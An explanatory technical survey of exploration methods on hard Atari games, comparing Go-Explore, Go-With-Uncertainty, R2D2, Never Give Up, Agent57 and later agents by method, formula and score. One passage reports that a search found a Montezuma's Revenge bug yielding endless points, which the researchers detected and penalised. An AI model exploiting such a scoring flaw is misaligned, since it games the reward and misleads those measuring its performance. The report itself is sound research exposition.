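The levels of Montezuma's Revenge are nearly identical from the third on, so an agent that can pass the third can keep going. This partly explains the highest scores on the game. In 2019, after Ecoffet and colleagues removed the usual limit of 400,000 frames per game, one agent passed 1,441 levels and scored 18 million.

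### Skiing, Solaris and the claim to have solved every game

On Skiing, the 2021 agents averaged −3,660, equivalent to a clean run of 36.6 seconds and better than the human average of −4,337. On Solaris, they averaged 19,671, compared with 12,327 for people and 3,282 for RND. The agents used no domain knowledge in either game.

These results are a little surprising for Skiing, where the main difficulty is credit assignment. Several features of the second phase probably help. The backward algorithm starts training near the finish, so the first gates the agent learns to pass come only moments before the penalty for missing them. The discount factor is 0.999. Ecoffet and colleagues also scaled rewards to suit each game instead of clipping them, so the size of the final penalty still matters. The search had already found runs averaging −4,242, and the second phase improved on them by almost six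 seconds.

The *Nature* study claims that Go-Explore solves all previously unsolved Atari games, where "unsolved" means that no earlier algorithm had beaten the average human score when tested with sticky actions. Agent57 passed the human average on all 57 games at about the same time, and Never Give Up had scored above zero on Pitfall!, but neither result counts under this definition because neither agent was tested with sticky actions.

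Ecoffet and colleagues trained finished Go-Explore agents for only 11 games, which were unsolved or hard to explore. For the other 44 games in their collection, they report only that the search found routes with better-than-human scores in the deterministic game, and they note that existing algorithms already played those games well. Each finished agent took about 30 billion frames, including ten searches of 2 billion each, except for the Solaris agents, which took 40 billion. RND's main results used just under 2 billion frames.

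### Does restoring a saved game change the problem?

Irpan's larger objection was that Go-Explore's training setup made the problem easier than the one other researchers were working on. Go-Explore's search needs a game that is either deterministic or able to resume from any chosen state, and the backward algorithm also needs the ability to resume. An agent such as RND's has neither advantage. It has to reach every distant room by playing from the start, with sticky actions interfering.

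Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that there should be separate benchmarks for problems where an agent must handle randomness only once it is deployed and problems where it must also handle randomness during training. They argued that most practical applications are of the first kind, because learning by trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so engineers already train in simulators, which they can save, restore and make deterministic. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore limited their claims to versions of the two games that allow deterministic training.

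The sticky-action tests settle part of the dispute by showing that the finished agents respond to what is on the screen, and that their scores are a fair measure of how well they play. They don't show how well Go-Explore would have done if it had explored under the same rules as RND.

Ecoffet and colleagues also identified a case in which their approach could fail. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy road with a footbridge some distance away. A search that saves its progress after every lucky step will eventually make it straight through the traffic. Because this route is shorter, it replaces the one over the bridge, and the second phase must then learn from a route that nobody could follow reliably. They did not find this to be a major obstacle in the Atari games.

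The strongest answer to Irpan was policy-based Go-Explore, a 2021 variant that never restores a state. A neural network learns to travel to any cell in the archive, with sticky actions on throughout. Sending it directly to a distant cell did not work well, so the program directs it to the next cell along the stored route and gives it a small reward for each one it reaches. The network may skip up to nine cells ahead. If it gets stuck, the program gradually makes its actions more random. On arrival, it explores either by taking random actions or by heading for further cells, and the second method discovered about four times as many new cells.

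This variant averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall! after 10 billion. Go-Explore can therefore beat the average human score without restoring states, though restoring them evidently helps a great deal. With the same kind of domain knowledge, the version that restores states scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall! as the policy-based variant did. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based variant only with domain knowledge, so their results don't show whether it could beat the human average with neither restored states nor domain knowledge.

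Guo and colleagues had independently developed a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL), in 2019. It also keeps an archive based on domain knowledge and trains a network to follow stored routes, but after reaching the end of a route it explores only with random actions. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored roughly 18,000 points more than DTSIL on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 more on Pitfall!, even though DTSIL was tested without sticky actions, which is easier.

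### Later searches: TopoExplore and Go-With-Uncertainty

The part of Go-Explore with the most potential for improvement is how it chooses where to resume. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to the cell-selection formula to favour cells around an enclosed gap in the archive, such as a room that the search has surrounded but not entered. In five of six paired runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the search entered such a room sooner with the extra term. The score did not change, because the game has few such rooms, and Pitfall! has none.

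Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, make a more thorough change. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, comes from Google Research and does away with cells and the archive of places to revisit. It runs 128 copies of the game, in four groups of 32, with sticky actions on during the search:

1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly keeps to it for a short stretch, 5 to 15 steps in Montezuma's Revenge. It stops early if it earns points.
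2. The program finds the surviving copy with the highest score in the group. If several are tied, it takes the one whose screen is least familiar, as measured by RND's prediction error.
3. Copies that have lost a life restart from that leader's saved state. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
4. If every copy in a group has died, the program takes each one back to an earlier saved state.
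5. After 10 to 20 rounds in Montezuma's Revenge, the whole group moves to its leader's position. A group whose best score is below the overall best moves to the overall leader.

The search thus uses RND's measure of novelty only to choose which copy to continue from, and no agent has to learn to pursue novelty. The measure is still essential, because when Mhammedi and Cohan chose among the surviving copies at random, the search never completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

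The search found routes averaging 98,249 points on that game within 400 million frames, while Go-Explore's 2021 search averaged 24,758 after 2 billion. After a second phase based on the backward algorithm, the final agents, playing with sticky actions, averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall!. The weakest of ten training runs on Pitfall! averaged 97,090, and the overall average almost equals the score Go-Explore reached using domain knowledge.

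Better exploration accounts for only part of the improvement. Mhammedi and Cohan also changed the second phase, splitting each route into as many as ten sections and training on all of them at once, for 15 to 20 billion frames. Some of their best agents on Montezuma's Revenge learned to wait near the first room until its key reappeared, which let them avoid long journeys to fetch the other keys.

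Using sticky actions during the search answers the objection about determinism, but the method still depends on restoring states in both phases. It can therefore still save its progress after a lucky escape, as in the busy road example. The consistently high final scores suggest that this did little harm in these games.

The search also had help specific to each game. In Pitfall!, Mhammedi and Cohan switched off the 20-minute limit by resetting the clock in the console's memory at every step, then restored the limit for training and testing the final agents. They also treated any loss of points as a death, so a copy that touched a rolling log went no further.

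For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote a detector for a bug their search had found. An explorer who jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform can lose a key and earn points without opening a door, and because the first room's key reappears, he can repeat this forever. The program marked any copy that did so as dead. Mhammedi and Cohan describe their results as free of domain-specific knowledge. This is true in that the search never received room numbers or positions, but someone had to know the games to write these rules.

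## Adding memory and novelty within an episode: R2D2 and Never Give Up

Go-Explore returns to a distant room by loading a saved game or following a stored route. DeepMind's 2019 and 2020 agents, R2D2 and Never Give Up (NGU), did neither and had to play every game from the start. R2D2's network can retain information from earlier in the game, and NGU also records the places the agent has already visited during that game.

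### R2D2: a network that remembers

Kapturowski and colleagues introduced R2D2, short for Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN, in 2019. It runs 256 copies of a game at once. A program called an actor plays each copy, using a recent version of the network and its own rate of random actions. The actors send their experience to one shared replay memory. A single learner trains the network on samples from it, favouring those where the network's estimates were furthest off. The learner regularly sends the updated network back to the actors.

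The network is recurrent, which means that it passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. DQN sees only the last four frames, but R2D2 can in principle remember a door it opened minutes ago. It also uses a discount factor of 0.997 and does not clip rewards. To keep large scores manageable, it compresses its value estimates with this function:

h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

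A value of 100 becomes about 9, and a value of 10,000 becomes 109. Large rewards therefore still count for more than small ones. This matters in Skiing, where clipping hides the size of the final penalty.

R2D2 trains its recurrent network on stretches of 80 steps from replay memory, most of which begin partway through a game. If the network started each stretch with a blank state, it would be learning from mid-game situations with no memory of the beginning, which hardly ever occur in play. R2D2 therefore saves the actor's recurrent state along with each stretch. This saved state becomes stale, though, because the network keeps changing and would now produce a different one. R2D2 reduces this mismatch with a warm-up known as burn-in. The current network first runs through the opening part of the stretch without learning from it, which brings its state closer to what it should be, and then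 trains on the rest.

R2D2 beat the average human on 52 of the 57 games with no exploration bonus. The exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Private Eye, a detective game with very sparse rewards. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) retrained R2D2 with Retrace, a slightly different learning target. This version averaged 2,300 on Montezuma's Revenge, −3.5 on Pitfall!, −11,082 on Skiing and 6,000 on Solaris. Its Montezuma's Revenge score is no better than PPO's without a bonus or a recurrent network, since remembering the game so far helps little if the agent rarely gets beyond the first few rooms.

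### A bonus that returns with every new game

Once the bonuses described earlier have faded, the agent has no incentive to return to places it has not finished exploring. NGU avoids this problem by measuring novelty mainly within the current episode. A room the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes earns a bonus again in the next one.

NGU recognises places by turning each screen into a short list of numbers, called features. It trains the network that produces them to predict, from the features of two consecutive screens, which action the agent took in between. The features therefore tend to include the character's position, which helps with this prediction, and leave out details such as a ticking clock, which don't. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module trained its features in the same way.

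Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the features in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step, so the agent almost never saw the same screen twice. With trained features, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack to an unexplored one. With untrained features, or with RND, it learned only to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode. The changing colours let it collect a bonus by moving back and forth between two squares.

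During a game, NGU adds the features of every screen to a memory, which it empties before the next game. The memory holds 30,000 entries, enough for a full 30-minute game at 15 decisions a second. At each step, the program finds the ten stored entries closest to the current one and computes a similarity, K, for each:

K = 0.001 / (d² / m + 0.001)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of features, and m is a running average of the squared distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. K is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The bonus within the episode is then:

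r_episodic = 1 / (√(sum of the ten K values) + 0.001)

The sum approximates a visit count, so this is another version of the 1/√N bonus. If the current state is at the typical distance from all ten neighbours, then d² / m = 1 for each, each K is about 0.001, their sum is about 0.01, and the bonus is about 9.9. If the state is identical to all ten, each K is 1, the sum is 10, and the bonus is about 0.32. The list of settings in *Never Give Up* gives the constant in K as 0.0001 instead of 0.001, which would raise the first bonus to about 31 and leave the second unchanged.

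RND supplies a slower measure of novelty, which lasts across games. NGU compares RND's prediction error on the current screen with its running average and standard deviation:

α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation

It then multiplies the episodic bonus by α, limited to between 1 and 5:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic · min(max(α, 1), 5)

The multiplier is 1 for a screen with average error and 3 for one whose error is two standard deviations above average. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the agent still earns the full episodic bonus for a familiar screen. It therefore always has a reason to explore, which explains the method's name.

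### Thirty-two policies in one network

The drawback of a permanent bonus is that an agent trained on it never learns to play purely for points. At NGU's highest setting, the bonus has a weight of 0.3, so a state with a bonus of 9.9 is worth about 3 points. A hundred such states are worth about as much as opening a door in Montezuma's Revenge, which earns 300 points.

NGU's solution is to learn 32 policies, or ways of playing, in the same network. An extra input tells the network which policy, j, to follow, and each policy has its own reward:

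r_j = r_extrinsic + β_j · r_intrinsic

The weight β_j runs from 0 for the purely score-seeking policy to 0.3 for the most exploratory, with most values close to one end or the other. The discount factor falls from 0.997 to 0.99 over the same range. Bonuses arrive at almost every step, so there is less need for a long time horizon in the exploratory policies. Unless they state otherwise, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the full agent's scores from the policy with a weight of 0.

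NGU builds on R2D2 partly because its bonus requires memory. The agent can get a large bonus or almost none for the same screen, depending on where it has already been in the episode. The screen does not show this history, but the recurrent network can keep track of it. NGU also gives the network the previous action, score reward and bonus as inputs.

In the standard version, each policy trains only on experience it gathered itself. The score-seeking policy benefits from the exploratory ones because they all share a network, which has already learned to recognise rooms and cross hazards. When the policies drew half their training data from one another, average performance on the hard-exploration games fell slightly.

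On Pitfall!, the full agent averaged −1.6 with two policies, −1.9 with eight, 5,000 with 16 and 8,400 with 32. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that a purely exploratory policy and a purely score-seeking one may behave very differently, and that adding intermediate policies makes training more efficient. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent scored slightly higher with two policies (11,100) than with 32 (10,400).

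### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

The main test used 35 billion frames and three training runs per game. Games began with up to 30 idle steps and did not use sticky actions. The table includes R2D2 with an RND bonus and two versions of NGU with a single exploratory policy.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 2,300 | −3.5 | 6,000 |
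| R2D2 with RND | 10,400 | −0.5 | 4,300 |
| NGU, one policy, no RND | 3,000 | 15,200 | 5,700 |
| NGU, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 | 5,900 |
| NGU, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 | 4,900 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 12,327 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, NGU did no better than R2D2 with a plain RND bonus. Removing RND from the 32-policy agent cut its score from 10,400 to 3,000, so novelty across episodes seems to matter most there. The episodic bonus made the difference on Pitfall!, where the 32-policy agent learned to explore an average of 46 screens per episode and crossed 14 of them before reaching its first treasure.

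The single-policy version without RND did best on Pitfall!, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many of the jungle screens look alike, so RND gives little extra reward for finding a new one. The clock keeps producing unfamiliar images even when the agent stays where it is. RND also tends to draw agents towards dangerous objects, and Pitfall! has many of them. Exploring and scoring require much the same behaviour in this game, so a single policy may be easier to learn than 32.

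These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The score of 15,200 has a spread of ±9,400 over three runs. Without RND, the 32-policy agent learned faster but reached a slightly lower final score of 7,700.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory of the 32 policies outscored the score-seeking one by 16,800 to 10,400. To score more than about 16,000, an agent has to reach the second level, which means saving keys instead of spending them on nearby doors. The exploratory policy earns bonuses along the way, while the score-seeking one has to connect saving keys early with points that come much later. On Pitfall!, the score-seeking policy did better in this comparison, averaging 7,800 to the exploratory policy's 1,300.

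Another experiment suggests that better features would help with the keys. The researchers gave a single-policy agent the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, read from the console's memory. They also emptied the episodic memory only after every three games, so the agent earned less reward for repeating what it had done in the previous game. It learned to try a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three games. Its average score rose from 14,660 in the first game to 34,040 in the third, in which it regularly reached the second level. With learned features, the agent did not vary its choices like this, presumably because those features barely reflect how many keys it is carrying.

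*Never Give Up* describes its method as the first to achieve a non-zero score, meaning a positive one, on Pitfall! without human demonstrations, hand-crafted features or changes to the state of the game. This excludes the agents that had learned from human play and Go-Explore's earlier success with domain knowledge and restored states.

### Skiing and Solaris

NGU beat the average human on 51 of the 57 games, one fewer than R2D2. Unlike R2D2, it beat the human average on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, but it fell short on Freeway, Ice Hockey, Robotank and Surround, where R2D2 had succeeded. Neither agent reached human level on Skiing or Solaris. On Skiing, NGU averaged −22,978, worse than random play and about twice as bad as R2D2's score.

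*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) changed NGU in three main ways. It used separate networks to estimate future points and future bonuses. It added a controller that favours whichever of the 32 policies has recently scored best, and allowed discount factors of up to 0.9999. It also doubled the length of the stretches of play used in training to 160 steps. The agent passed the human average on all 57 games, scoring −4,203 on Skiing and 44,200 on Solaris.

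Tests on R2D2 in the same study help explain what had gone wrong in these two games. In Skiing, the penalty for a gate missed 600 decisions before the finish keeps 16% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.997, but 94% with 0.9999. R2D2 with the higher factor averaged −4,596, close to the human average, though this setting made training unstable across the full set of games. On Solaris, R2D2 averaged 52,501 when trained on 160-step stretches, compared with 6,000 in the NGU study, which used 80-step stretches. Since R2D2 has no exploration bonus, the main obstacle in Solaris seems to have been credit assignment or memory rather than a failure to find rewards.

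Skiing was the last game on which Agent57 passed the human average, after 78 billion frames. Raposo and colleagues report that its best run needed 43.5 billion steps. Their own credit-assignment method, synthetic returns, reached human level in under 1.5 billion. Its network predicts each reward from the current state and all the earlier states in the game:

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) · sum of c(earlier states)

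The term b covers what the current state explains by itself. Each c is the contribution of one earlier state, and g, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether those contributions matter at the current moment. On entering a state, the agent receives that state's c as a reward. On Skiing, the agent worked best when it trained only on these synthetic rewards and ignored the game's score.

Raposo and colleagues also tried the method on a simpler game in which the agent catches falling balls and learns only at the end how many it caught. The agent caught all 20 balls with synthetic returns and averaged 13 without them. The learned rewards rose sharply at each catch, which shows that the network had attributed the final total to individual catches. Skiing similarly delays the penalty for missed gates until the end.

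The comparison with Agent57 makes synthetic returns look somewhat better than they are. Agent57 used one set of training parameters for all 57 games, while Raposo and colleagues tuned their agent for Skiing and compared the best runs. Their results also depended heavily on the training parameters.

### The cost in data

DeepMind's agents needed far more experience than the earlier count-based ones. The table converts the training budgets into continuous play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second.

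| Agent | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with PixelCNN pseudo-counts | 150 million | 29 days |
| RND, main results | 2 billion | 1 year |
| RND, largest experiment | 16 billion | 8 years |
| Go-Explore (2021), most finished agents | 30 billion | 16 years |
| R2D2 and NGU | 35 billion | 18 years |
| Agent57, to pass the human average on Skiing | 78 billion | 41 years |

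The amount of training needed has since fallen substantially. In 2022, DeepMind's MEME, a successor to Agent57, passed the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames.

Wayfarer, from October 2026, works under tighter limits, learning from a single running copy of the game for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Like NGU, it trains its features by predicting the agent's own actions, but it compares screens that may be several steps apart. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had pointed out that NGU's comparison of consecutive screens could miss the delayed effects of an action.

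Wayfarer uses these features to learn skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and can then choose each skill as a single decision. This reduces the route to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge to a handful of decisions. Lintunen and Machado compared the agent with Rainbow and IQN, which also learn from one copy of the game, and with DreamerV3, which uses several copies and learns partly from imagined play. Wayfarer scored highest on Montezuma's Revenge, though still below the human average. Rainbow led on Skiing and DreamerV3 on Solaris. None of the four scored above zero on Pitfall!.
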